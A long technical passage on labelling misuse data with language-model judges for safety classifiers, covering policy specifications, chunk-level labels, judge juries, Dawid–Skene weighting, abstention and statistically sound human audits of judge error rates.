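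In a test on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, six models labelled each conversation twice, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the specification. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the specification, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. The specification helped less with hate speech, which has clearer boundaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's disagreements with Opus over hateful content fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

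Part of the 57-fold reduction in disagreement probably comes from the models flagging fewer conversations. The specifications exclude many things that a short definition catches, including fiction, hostility towards an AI and dual-use security questions. Two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two in 1,000, however badly they apply the policy. The exclusions are useful because they cover the kinds of request that judges over-flag, but the reduction is weak evidence of how well the models agree on real harm.

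Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people on 392 HarmBench requests. Three models disagreed about non-violent crime in 8.4% of cases, while three human annotators with the same document disagreed in 30.1%. The difference is about 85 requests, and the treatment of piracy could explain all of it. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators didn't treat it as one in about 100 copyright cases.

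There is less evidence on accuracy than on agreement. The first harassment specification missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the rest. After several rounds of changes, these rates fell to 48% and 1.2%, but there were only about 40 harassing requests, so the later version caught about seven more. Most of the early misses were requests for defamatory material about named politicians, and the first version had explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures. A detailed policy can make judges agree on its author's mistakes. The study didn't test which parts of a specification help most, so it doesn't show whether a shorter one would be enough.

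Kramár and colleagues had less success with rewriting instructions. They wrote eight alternatives to the prompt that Gemini models used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some added instructions to correct mistakes found in existing classifiers, while others were much simpler than the original. Some prompts gave fewer false alarms and some fewer misses, but none beat the original on both. The results lay roughly along a line, as if rewording had mainly made the model stricter or more lenient.

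These results are compatible. Berlin and Swanda started from a single paragraph, whereas the Gemini prompt seems to have been fairly good already. Kramár and colleagues also measured false alarms on ordinary traffic unrelated to security, where Gemini 2.5 Flash with the original prompt wrongly flagged only 0.3% of requests. It wrongly flagged 14% of benign security requests, but a new prompt could have halved that rate without affecting the comparison.

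A better policy should help most with benign sensitive requests. Suppose that, in the worked example, clear rulings on defensive security work cut the judge's error rate on those requests from 30% to 10% and change nothing else. Wrong flags would then fall from 29,700 to 11,700, and precision would rise from 21% to 41%.

Applying a long policy also requires a capable judge. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, over-flagged in 93% of its disagreements with Opus under the specifications, typically because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. Larger models had fewer disagreements. In most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and the right answer depended on how suspicious to be of the user.

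### Choosing how much text to label

Alfano and colleagues label chunks of a conversation, because one label for a long conversation doesn't show where the harm is. A language model chooses the chunk boundaries from a list of candidates based on paragraphs, sentences and code structure, and it keeps together text that serves the same operation. A chunk can contain both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it. If the label covered only the command, a probe that flagged the reasoning would be counted as wrong.

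To test whether chunk labels were worth the extra work, they trained pairs of probes with the same architecture, starting weights and data. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per conversation, which was "harmful" if any chunk was labeled harmful. The scores below measure how well a probe ranks harmful items above benign ones while flagging at most 10% of the benign items. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

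| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding conversations that contain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at detecting that a conversation contained harm, but poor at locating it. This held at all three learning rates. Since both sets of labels came from the same judgments, the difference must come from the unit of labelling and how the training loss used it.

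Harmful conversations contain a lot of harmless text. The false-alarm rates that Alfano and colleagues report imply that about half of the benign chunks in their test data come from conversations that also contain harm. If every chunk inherited its conversation's label, only about 35% of the chunks labeled harmful would be harmful. The probe's training method instead gave most weight to the highest-scoring parts of each conversation, but the labels didn't indicate which parts should score highest.

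A developer who wants to block a particular reply needs chunk labels. Conversation labels are enough to decide which users a reviewer should look at, and they require fewer judgments. In both cases, the judge needs the earlier turns as context. Berlin and Swanda label whole conversations because some attacks build up over many turns that look innocuous, and the Iris judge reads each chunk with the conversation leading up to it.

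Human labels can have the same problem. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset from Nvidia, annotators gave each pair of prompt and response a single label, so a harmful prompt made the pair unsafe even if the response was a refusal. Guard models that learned to classify responses from those labels did no better than chance, with F1 scores (which combine precision with the share of harmful responses caught) of 0.511 and 0.521 on two test sets. Models trained after language models had relabelled the responses in the unsafe pairs scored at least 0.74 on both.

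### Combining several judgments

Ghosh and colleagues did that relabelling by majority vote among three open models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B). A developer can also query one model several times, using the same prompt or different wordings.

Repeating one prompt removes only the randomness in the model's output. Averaging labels across several wordings also reduces the variation that Zhang measured, so the labels no longer depend on a single wording, but the average isn't necessarily right. A jury of different models can also cancel mistakes peculiar to one of them. None of these methods removes a mistake that most of the judgments share.

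The table shows how many of 100 benign requests on sensitive topics a majority vote is expected to flag wrongly, if each judge alone wrongly flags 30.

| Source of the errors | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 30 | 21.6 | 9.9 |
| 20 shared, 10 random | 30 | 23.4 | 20.2 |
| All shared | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the middle row, every judge flags the same 20 requests and has a 12.5% chance of flagging each of the other 80. Using nine judges removes nearly all the random errors but none of the shared ones.

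Voting can even increase errors. Majority voting reduces random errors only if each judge is right more than half the time, and the judge in the worked example misses 68% of disguised requests. A majority of three such judges would miss 76% of them, and a majority of nine would miss 87%, even with independent errors. Flagging a request whenever any of three judges flags it would cut those misses to 31% but raise wrong flags on benign sensitive requests from 30% to 66%.

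Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of real models overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. From the average correlation φ between two judges' errors, Kohli calculated how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth:

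effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates as the panel's members would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

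The questions weren't about safety, and many were ambiguous. By the same measure, the human annotators were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so some of the overlap comes from the questions. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found judges making the same mistakes on harmful responses, so a developer shouldn't assume that misuse judges are more independent. A jury still has one advantage over the best single judge, since a developer can use it without the reference labels needed to find out which judge is best.

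If a developer does use a jury, its members should make different mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues considered a fourth model, Nemotron-4-340B, and dropped it because its labels correlated strongly with those of the two Mistral models. However, they chose the jury and its prompt for agreement with WildGuard, an existing guard model, on 2,000 examples, rather than with human labels. A jury chosen that way may share WildGuard's weaknesses, such as missing harm surrounded by harmless text.

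### Weighting the judges

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, regardless of accuracy. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979, estimates each judge's reliability without reference labels and weights its verdicts accordingly. The usual procedure starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct and computing each judge's false positive rate α and miss rate β against them. It then uses those rates to estimate the probability that each request is harmful, replaces the majority verdicts with these probabilities, and repeats until the estimates converge.

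We calculate the probability from the odds that the request is harmful. Before any verdict, these odds are π / (1 − π), where π is the base rate. Each flag multiplies the odds by (1 − β) / α, and each judge's decision not to flag multiplies them by β / (1 − α). For the judge in the worked example, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.03, or about 27.

This multiplication is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true label. The table shows how dependence between errors affects the probability that a request is harmful when every judge flags it, using the error rates from the worked example.

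| Judges, all flagging | Dawid–Skene estimate | True value if judges err independently within each group | True value if judges are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 47% | 21% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 73% | 21% |

The third column is a favourable case in which the judges share no quirks. But they all make more errors on benign sensitive requests, so their wrong flags still concentrate on the same 90,000 requests. The model uses a single α of 3% for all benign requests and treats three flags as near-certain proof of harm, although more than a quarter of requests with three flags are harmless.

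The estimates in the table assume that the developer knows α and β. In practice the model has to infer them from the verdicts, and if the judges share a mistake, the model treats it as correct and overestimates their reliability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of them closely related, in which assuming independence gives the wrong label even with the correct error rates. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

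Misuse judges often lean strongly towards flagging or towards missing harm, and Dawid–Skene can represent this. An alternative called GLAD gives each item its own difficulty, which may suit sensitive topics better, but it can't represent the lean because it describes each judge by a single ability score and assumes symmetric errors, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026).

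Disagreement between judges is probably more informative than agreement. It identifies requests that are worth reviewing more closely, and it can reveal gaps in the policy, which is what Berlin and Swanda use it for.

### Leaving doubtful cases unlabelled

When verdicts conflict, the developer can also leave the item without a label. This is called abstention. Alfano and colleagues build it into the procedure that labels each chunk for the Iris probe. The judge works through a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy, with a separate call to a language model at each step:

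1. The judge reads the chunk and the conversation before it, and answers the first question.
2. A clear answer leads to the next question along one branch of the graph.
3. An uncertain answer leads to more specific questions, or the judge follows both branches.
4. Each path ends in a verdict of harmful or harmless.
5. If every path that is still open ends in the same verdict, the chunk gets that label. Otherwise it gets none.

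A user might ask for help scanning a network without stating a purpose. (The questions here are invented, but they follow the policy's distinction between defensive, dual-use and offensive techniques.) The judge confidently classifies scanning as dual-use, so the next question is whether the purpose is malicious. The judge's answer is uncertain, and a more specific question about whether the user has permission doesn't resolve it. Yes and no lead to different labels, one harmful and the other harmless, so the chunk stays unlabelled. If a user instead asks for a patch to their own software, the judge's answer on whether the flaw is exploitable may also be uncertain. But both answers lead to the harmless label, because the policy always allows writing patches, so the chunk is labelled. A simpler rule that dropped every chunk with an uncertain answer would have discarded it.

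All this takes far more computation than asking for a verdict once. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that scored each chunk in a single call, detected 72.7% of the harmful test chunks, compared with 93.1% for the probe. The comparison favours the probe, because the same labelling procedure produced the probe's training labels and the test labels. It still suggests that one call and many calls can give quite different verdicts.

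An unlabelled chunk stays in the conversation as context for later chunks but adds nothing to the loss. Abstention therefore keeps doubtful labels out of training, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. If the judge confidently treats all exploit code as malicious, every open path will end in "harmful", and benign exploit code will enter training with the wrong label.

Abstention also changes the mix of the data. Suppose the developer in the worked example collects three judgments per request and keeps a label only when all three agree. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that errors in the three judgments are independent within each group.

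| Group | Requests | Labelled harmful | Labelled benign | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, ordinary | 900,000 | 0 | 891,924 | 8,076 |
| Benign, sensitive topic | 90,000 | 2,430 | 30,870 | 56,700 |
| Harmful, plain | 7,500 | 6,636 | 0 | 864 |
| Harmful, disguised | 2,500 | 82 | 786 | 1,632 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 9,148 | 923,580 | 67,272 |

Precision rises from 21% to 73%, and the developer loses less than 7% of the requests. But the 67,272 lost requests include 63% of the benign sensitive requests and 65% of the disguised ones, which are the cases a classifier most needs to learn. Of the 868 disguised requests that keep a label, 91% are mislabeled, up from 68% before abstention. Abstention removed most of the disguised requests on which the judgments differed and kept those on which all three were wrong.

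If the developer applies the same rule to the test data, the test won't show the losses. Among the requests that keep a label, the false positive rate is 0.3% instead of 3%, and the miss rate is 10% instead of 20%. A classifier tested only on those requests will also look better than it is, because live traffic includes the hard cases that the rule removed. Alfano and colleagues exclude unlabelled chunks from both the training loss and evaluation, so the Iris probe's 93.1% detection rate applies only to harm clear enough for the judge to label.

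Keeping the doubtful cases as a separate class avoids some of this. In Aegis 2.0, annotators could mark an item "Needs Caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items with human labels, or 13%. Ghosh and colleagues treated these items as safe when training their classifier, which makes it permissive. A developer who wants a stricter classifier can treat them as unsafe without relabelling anything.

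There is no good reason to drop hard cases from the test set. The developer can draw the test set before abstention removes any requests, and have people label the requests on which the judgments disagree. Some of these will be ambiguous under the policy, and the developer should report the classifier's results on them separately.

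## Auditing judge labels against human review

An audit sample is a set of requests drawn from the judge-labelled data, to which people give reference labels. Correcting training requires a sample that can be used to estimate the judge's false positive rate α and miss rate β, both overall and for each kind of request that the judge handles differently. A few thousand reviews have to represent a million labels, so the choice of requests to review matters a great deal.

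### Why reviewing flagged requests is not enough

The audit that takes the least human labelling covers only the responses the judge flagged, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One attack in that study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all of them fail, so reviewers labelling the unflagged responses would have spent their time on ones they and the judge agreed were harmless. The researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove the false positives.

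In the worked example, 1,000 random flagged requests contain about 212 harmful ones, so the developer estimates precision at 21%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The same reviews nearly determine α. They imply about 29,700 wrong flags, and because nearly all requests are benign, α is about 3% whether the judge missed no harmful requests or 20,000.

The flagged requests give no information about β, because they would look the same whether the judge had missed nothing (β = 0%) or had missed 8,000 requests (β = 50%).

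Adding a random sample of unflagged requests gives only a rough estimate of β. A sample of 1,000 contains about two harmful requests on average, and there is a 12% chance that it contains none. If the developer finds two, the 95% interval for the total number of misses is about 230 to 6,900, which puts β between 3% and 46%.

The precision of β depends almost entirely on how many harmful requests the reviewers find, rather than how many requests they read. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI scanners that search records of AI agents for flaws in the benchmark. They aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws to measure the share a scanner catches, which means reading about 1,000 records if one in ten has a flaw. At the worked example's base rate of 1%, reviewers would need to read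 about 10,000 randomly sampled requests to find 100 harmful ones, and a β of 20% would still have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

### Finding the missed requests

The remedy is to divide the unflagged requests into strata, some much richer in misses than others, and to sample each stratum at random. The strata must be based on something other than the judge's verdict, such as a second judge's verdict, the user's earlier flagged requests, or the score of a first misuse classifier trained on the judge's labels. Such a classifier can catch cases that the judge got wrong.

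Suppose a first classifier picks out 20,000 suspicious requests from the 962,300 unflagged ones, and these contain 1,500 of the judge's 2,000 misses. A review of 1,000 of these requests will find about 75 misses, compared with about two in a random sample of 1,000 from all the unflagged requests. The estimates are valid even if the classifier is inaccurate, because people label a random sample of every stratum. A poor classifier only makes the estimates less precise.

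The other 942,300 unflagged requests still contain 500 misses. A random sample of 1,000 will find none of them about 59% of the time, and the developer may be tempted to conclude that there are none. *SemReuse* (2026), which deals with database queries that language models answer, gives the relevant bound. If a pool of *M* items contains at least *A* positives, the probability that a random sample of *m* items includes none is at most

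(1 − *A*/*M*)^*m*

With *M* = 942,300 and *m* = 1,000, the probability of finding no misses falls to 5% when *A* is about 2,800. A sample with no misses is therefore compatible with up to about 2,800 misses in the pool, more than the judge made in the whole dataset. *SemReuse* continues searching in bands, from the highest scores to the lowest, until this bound is low enough. It fixes the order of the bands before sampling starts, so the results can't influence where it searches next.

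How many low-scoring requests to review depends on whether the judge makes confident mistakes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes, and checked it on a sample stratified by the model's probability scores. Most of the reviews went to reports scored between 0.30 and 0.95, where the researchers expected nearly all the errors, and only 25 went to reports scored below 0.30. This is efficient if the model's errors get intermediate scores. But a misuse judge can be confidently wrong about a disguised request, and finding no harmful requests in 25 reviews would rule out only a harmful share above 11%. In the worked example's remaining pool, 11% is more than 100,000 requests.

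Stratified sampling gives more precise estimates when the strata are well chosen. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulated a classifier that catches 95% of a rare class. With random sampling, the estimated catch rate had a spread of 0.034. Drawing 60 items from each of ten strata reduced the spread to 0.014.

Real audits may gain less. Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per benchmark and still struggled to reach 100 confirmed faults. They estimated that the scanner using GPT-5.4 to look for broken tools caught 74% of faulty records (interval 42% to 100%) and correctly left alone 89% of sound ones (interval 88% to 90%). They stratified only by whether a record was flagged, so finding the missed faults still depended on chance.

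### Estimating the error rates

A stratified sample contains far more harmful requests than the data does, so the developer has to weight each reviewed request by the number of requests it represents. If a stratum has *N* requests and people review *n* of them, each has the weight *w* = *N*/*n*. The estimates are then

α = (total weight of requests with judge label harmful and reference label benign) / (total weight of requests with reference label benign)

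β = (total weight of requests with judge label benign and reference label harmful) / (total weight of requests with reference label harmful)

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because *n*/*N* is the probability that a request enters the sample. The table shows a typical result with 1,000 reviews in each stratum.

| Stratum | Requests | Weight | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
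|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 37,700 | 37.7 | 212 | 7,992 |
| Unflagged, suspicious | 20,000 | 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Unflagged, other | 942,300 | 942.3 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate of α is 3.0%, which matches the true value. Without weights it would be 29%, because flagged requests make up a third of the sample but less than 4% of the data. The weighted estimate of β is 1,500/9,492, or 16%, below the true 20%. If the reviewers had found one harmful request in the last stratum, it would have counted as 942 misses and raised the estimate to 23%.

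The usual confidence interval formula fails here because it computes each stratum's uncertainty from the variation among the reviewed requests. None of the reviewed requests in the last stratum were harmful, so the formula gives that stratum zero uncertainty. The resulting interval for β, 13% to 19%, excludes the true value. *Counting the Uncounted* faced the same problem when reviewers found no false positives, and solved it by drawing the rate from a probability distribution that allows for errors missing from the sample.

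For each stratum, a developer can draw a plausible harmful share from a Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½) distribution, where *x* is the number of harmful requests reviewers found among the *n* they checked. The developer then computes α and β from the shares drawn, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results for each. In the example, the interval for β becomes roughly 14% to 33%, while α stays between 2.9% and 3.1%.

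*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) computes intervals on the logit scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which improves them when a rate is near 0 or 1. Using this scale can't restore the uncertainty missing from the estimate for a stratum where reviewers found no cases.

### Error rates by topic, language and disguise

The same formulas give α and β for a group if the sums include only requests from that group. Suppose the suspicious stratum contains all 300 of the plain harmful requests that the judge missed, along with 1,200 disguised ones. The 3,000 reviews would then typically give these results:

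| Group | Judge errors found | Correct flags found | Estimated error rate | 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, ordinary | 72 | n/a | 0.3% | 0.23–0.37% | 0.3% |
| Benign, sensitive topic | 716 | n/a | 30% | 29–31% | 30% |
| Harmful, plain | 15 | 191 | 4% | 3–27% | 4% |
| Harmful, disguised | 60 | 21 | 60% | 50–83% | 68% |

The figures for benign requests are precise enough to correct training by topic. This correction requires a topic label for every request, not just the reviewed ones, but an automatic topic classifier can supply the labels. The upper limits for harmful requests are high because the last stratum could contain many misses of either kind.

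Stratifying by topic as well would fix part of this. Plain harmful requests are all on sensitive topics, and at most 63,300 of the unflagged requests are on those topics. If reviewers checked another 1,000 sensitive requests outside the suspicious stratum and found nothing harmful, the upper limit on plain misses there would be about 190, and the upper limit for plain harmful requests would fall from 27% to between 6% and 7%.

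Languages need their own strata too. If a language makes up 2% of requests overall and in each stratum, only about 20 of the 1,000 reviewed flags would be in that language, leaving its precision uncertain by 18 percentage points either way. The review of the suspicious stratum would find only one or two misses in that language. But the language would have only about 750 flagged and 400 suspicious requests in total, so reviewers who read the language could check a large part of them.

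Disguise is harder to stratify by because someone has to read a request to know it is disguised. Reviewers can record the framing they see, such as fiction, a claimed profession or encoded text. They should also do this for benign requests, since a judge that has learned to associate role play with misuse will over-flag harmless stories, and reviewers can detect this only by estimating α separately for that framing.

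### Dividing a fixed budget

How best to divide the reviews depends on what the developer wants to know. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared three ways of choosing which of a model's answers to check, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of reviews. Proportional allocation follows the strata's sizes. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes into account how much the outcome varies within each stratum:

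*n* ∝ *N* √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of correct answers in the stratum. With 200 reviews of GPT-5.5's answers to a set of exam questions, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.6 points under equal allocation, 2.5 under proportional and 2.4 under Neyman. Equal allocation had the largest error because most answers were in one or two confidence bands, and it assigned too many reviews to the others.

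Proportional allocation is the worst of the three for estimating β, because β concerns a rare class. In the version of Neyman's rule adapted for β, *p* is the share of harmful requests in a stratum, and the right-hand side is multiplied by β for the flagged stratum and by 1 − β for the unflagged ones. The multipliers differ because an error in the number of misses shifts β more than an equal error in the number of correct flags. The table compares ways of allocating 3,000 reviews in the worked example.

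| Allocation | Flagged | Suspicious | Other unflagged | Misses found | Standard error of β (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 113 | 60 | 2,827 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76 | 5.7 |
| Neyman, adapted to β | 375 | 513 | 2,112 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Compromise | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 57 | 4.9 |

The adapted Neyman allocation puts most reviews into the stratum where reviewers find almost no misses, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there. With equal allocation, reviewers find nearly twice as many misses. These examples show what kinds of request the judge misses and can help the developer search for similar wrong labels. With the compromise allocation, reviewers find 57 misses and the estimate loses little precision, so it is a sensible choice when the audit needs both a precise estimate and examples of misses.

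Neyman's rule needs the harmful share of each stratum, but the developer doesn't know these shares in advance. Choi and colleagues first review ten items per stratum and add half a success and half a failure to the counts, so that no estimated share is exactly 0 or 1. Ten reviews are far too few when harm is rare, and an earlier audit would give better estimates. In the last stratum, ten reviews would almost certainly find no harm, and the adjustment would put the harmful share at 4.5%, more than 80 times the true value. The rule would then assign nearly all the remaining unflagged reviews to that stratum.

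If a pilot decides the allocation, simply pooling its results with the later ones can bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot items as they are and using the later sample to estimate only the rest of the stratum.

Varying the review rate across strata doesn't always save many human reviews. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that doing so with two strata reduced the number of reviews by at most 12.9%, in a case where the judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in the other. The gains for β are larger because harmful requests are spread very unevenly.

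For some groups of labels, a developer only needs to know that they are good enough to leave alone. *SemReuse* gives the number of reviews that would justify this if none of them finds an error:

*m* = ln δ / ln ρ

Here ρ is the required share of correct labels and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a 5% risk, 59 reviews that find no errors are enough to show that at least 95% of the labels are correct, and 299 are enough for 99%. The number of reviews needed doesn't depend on the size of the group.

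### Auditing as the data arrives

A developer who labels traffic continuously will want to check the results as they come in and stop once the interval is narrow enough. But each ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so a developer who checks often enough and stops when the result seems convincing will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, present a method that stays valid however often anyone looks. It estimates the average of the human labels, such as the share of items that people would call harmful:

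1. One or more judges score each new item.
2. The method sets a probability of human review and decides at random whether to request one. Until about 30 human labels are available, the probability is the same for every item.
3. After that, the probability is proportional to how much human labels vary among items with similar features and judge scores, as estimated from earlier reviews. It never falls below a fixed minimum.
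4. Each human label gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of review. The judges' scores on all the items, reviewed or not, help to reduce the remaining uncertainty.
5. The method updates the interval, and the developer can stop or continue.

The interval comes from imaginary bets. For each possible value of the average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next human labels will be higher or lower than that value implies. If the value is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore excludes every value whose gambler has 20 units or more, and the remaining values form the interval.

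The method was used to measure how often a judge agrees with people on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. It needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. In simulations, the intervals remained valid when all the judges were biased in the same direction, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals stay valid because the items are chosen at random, so the audit needs more human labels when the judges are bad, but its results are still valid.

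One simulation compared ways of choosing items for human review. Choosing items on which the judges were uncertain was about as efficient as choosing uniformly at random, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed was much less efficient. Disagreement among judges may reveal gaps in the policy, but it poorly predicts where human labels vary.

The review probabilities again follow Neyman's rule, applied to one item at a time. In the worked example, reviewers would check a suspicious unflagged request about 11 times as often as any other unflagged request.

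The method has not been tested on anything as rare as misuse, though. The averages in the experiments were between 0.50 and 0.62, and an interval 10 points wide is too wide to be useful for a base rate of 1%. β is also a ratio of two averages (the share of requests that are missed harm and the share that are harmful), so a developer would need a valid interval for each. Gao and colleagues also assume that the human labels have no errors and that the traffic doesn't change.

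### Applying the rates to new data

Once α and β are known, a developer can estimate the base rate of a new batch from the judge's labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction. If *f* is the share of requests that the judge flags, then in the notation used here

π = (*f* − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the original data, the formula gives (0.0377 − 0.03)/0.77, or 1%, which is the correct base rate. Suppose that benign requests on sensitive topics then rise from 90,000 to 120,000 per million, while the judge and the number of harmful requests stay the same. The judge flags 4.7% of the new batch, and the formula with the old α gives a base rate of 2.2%. Harmful requests appear to have doubled, although only the mix of harmless requests has changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this kind of mismatch biases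 the correction and that the correction's own diagnostics would not detect it. Using a separate α for each topic avoids the problem in this case.

Estimated error rates also add uncertainty that more judge labels can't remove. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Its allowance for uncertainty has three terms. Only the first shrinks as the judge labels more data, while the other two depend on how many good and bad responses people have checked. The test performed far better with the judge's exact error rates than with estimates from the human-labelled set.

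For a rare class, the correction may not be worth using. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels it takes to measure a model's accuracy with a corrected judge and with direct review of a random sample. On one set of exam questions, using the judge saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge, and on another set it saved none. By their formula, estimating the base rate in the worked example with the corrected judge would take about five times as many human labels as reviewing requests at random. Sampling the flagged and unflagged requests separately would take only about a third as many as random review, so the judge's verdicts are more useful for deciding what to review than as measurements to correct.

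### Keeping reviewers independent of the judge

All these calculations assume that the reference labels don't depend on the judge. Showing reviewers the judge's verdict and asking them to confirm it breaks that assumption.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions affect human labels in an experiment with 410 paid annotators. Five people read each excerpt from community conversations and assigned themes to it. Some saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed, while others saw no suggestions. Without suggestions, the annotators' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, it included between 81% and 87%, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did little to change this. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels were the standard, although its own labels were the same.

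The suggestions didn't save time either. They increased agreement among annotators because everyone saw the same ones. High agreement between reviewers is therefore no evidence of accuracy if all of them have seen the judge's verdict. The themes were subjective and the annotators weren't specialists, so security experts applying a detailed policy might be harder to sway.

Even moderate deference to the judge would ruin an audit. If reviewers in the worked example accepted the judge's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, precision would appear to be 61% instead of 21%, and β would appear to be 4% instead of 20%.

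The judge's explanations can influence reviewers as much as its verdicts, so the developer should hide both. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) did this in an audit of 1,000 research papers, where the reviewer saw only the source text, the item to classify and the relevant passages of law. The developer should also shuffle requests from all strata together, since a reviewer who is told that a batch was flagged effectively knows the verdicts.

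Reviewers who ignore the judge entirely can miss problems that it detected. Mohl and colleagues let the reviewers of their test records see the scanners' output, and some of the faults would have been difficult or impossible to find without it. However, seeing the output may have led reviewers to overstate the scanners' accuracy. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label short texts by what they reveal about the speaker, used a better order, in which annotators made their own judgments before seeing the model's output. An expert then settled the disagreements, and the model was right in some of them.

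Having an expert recheck only the cases where the judge and the human reviewer disagree biases the audit in the judge's favour. The expert corrects reviewer mistakes that count against the judge but never sees those that match the judge's label. A developer can estimate this bias by also sending the expert a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers' mistakes can bias the estimated error rates as well as add noise. Choi and colleagues show that if the developer treats reviewers' labels as correct when some are wrong, the estimated rates describe how often the judge agrees with the reviewers, which can be very different from how often it is right.

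The distortion is severe when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 1% of benign requests harmful and miss 10% of harmful ones, regardless of the judge's label. If they reviewed every request in the worked example, they would label 9,000 harmful requests and 9,900 benign ones as harmful. The judge correctly labelled nearly all of those 9,900 requests benign, but the audit would count those correct labels as misses. The estimate of β would be 60% instead of 20%, while the estimate of α would rise only from 3.0% to 3.1%.

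Label accuracy that is adequate for flagged requests can therefore be far too low for unflagged ones. Most of the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* came from hired annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95%. Since 22% of the responses were harmful, a few percent of wrong labels had a limited effect. In the worked example, only 0.2% of unflagged requests are harmful, so reviewers who wrongly called 5% of the benign ones harmful would report more than 20 false misses for every real one.

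If the reviewers' own error rates are known, the developer can correct for them in each stratum:

corrected harmful share = (*r* − α_H) / (1 − α_H − β_H)

Here *r* is the share that reviewers call harmful, and α_H and β_H are the reviewers' false positive and miss rates. The formula follows from Choi and colleagues' correction, and it gives the true count of 2,000 misses if the rates are exact. But if the developer assumes that α_H is 1.0%, the formula gives about 900 misses when the true rate is 0.9% and about 3,100 when it is 1.1%.

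It is safer to have a second person check every unflagged request that a reviewer calls harmful. In the three-stratum audit, that means checking about 90 requests, of which about 20 would be false alarms. Checks in the last stratum matter most, because each false alarm there adds 942 nonexistent misses to the estimate.

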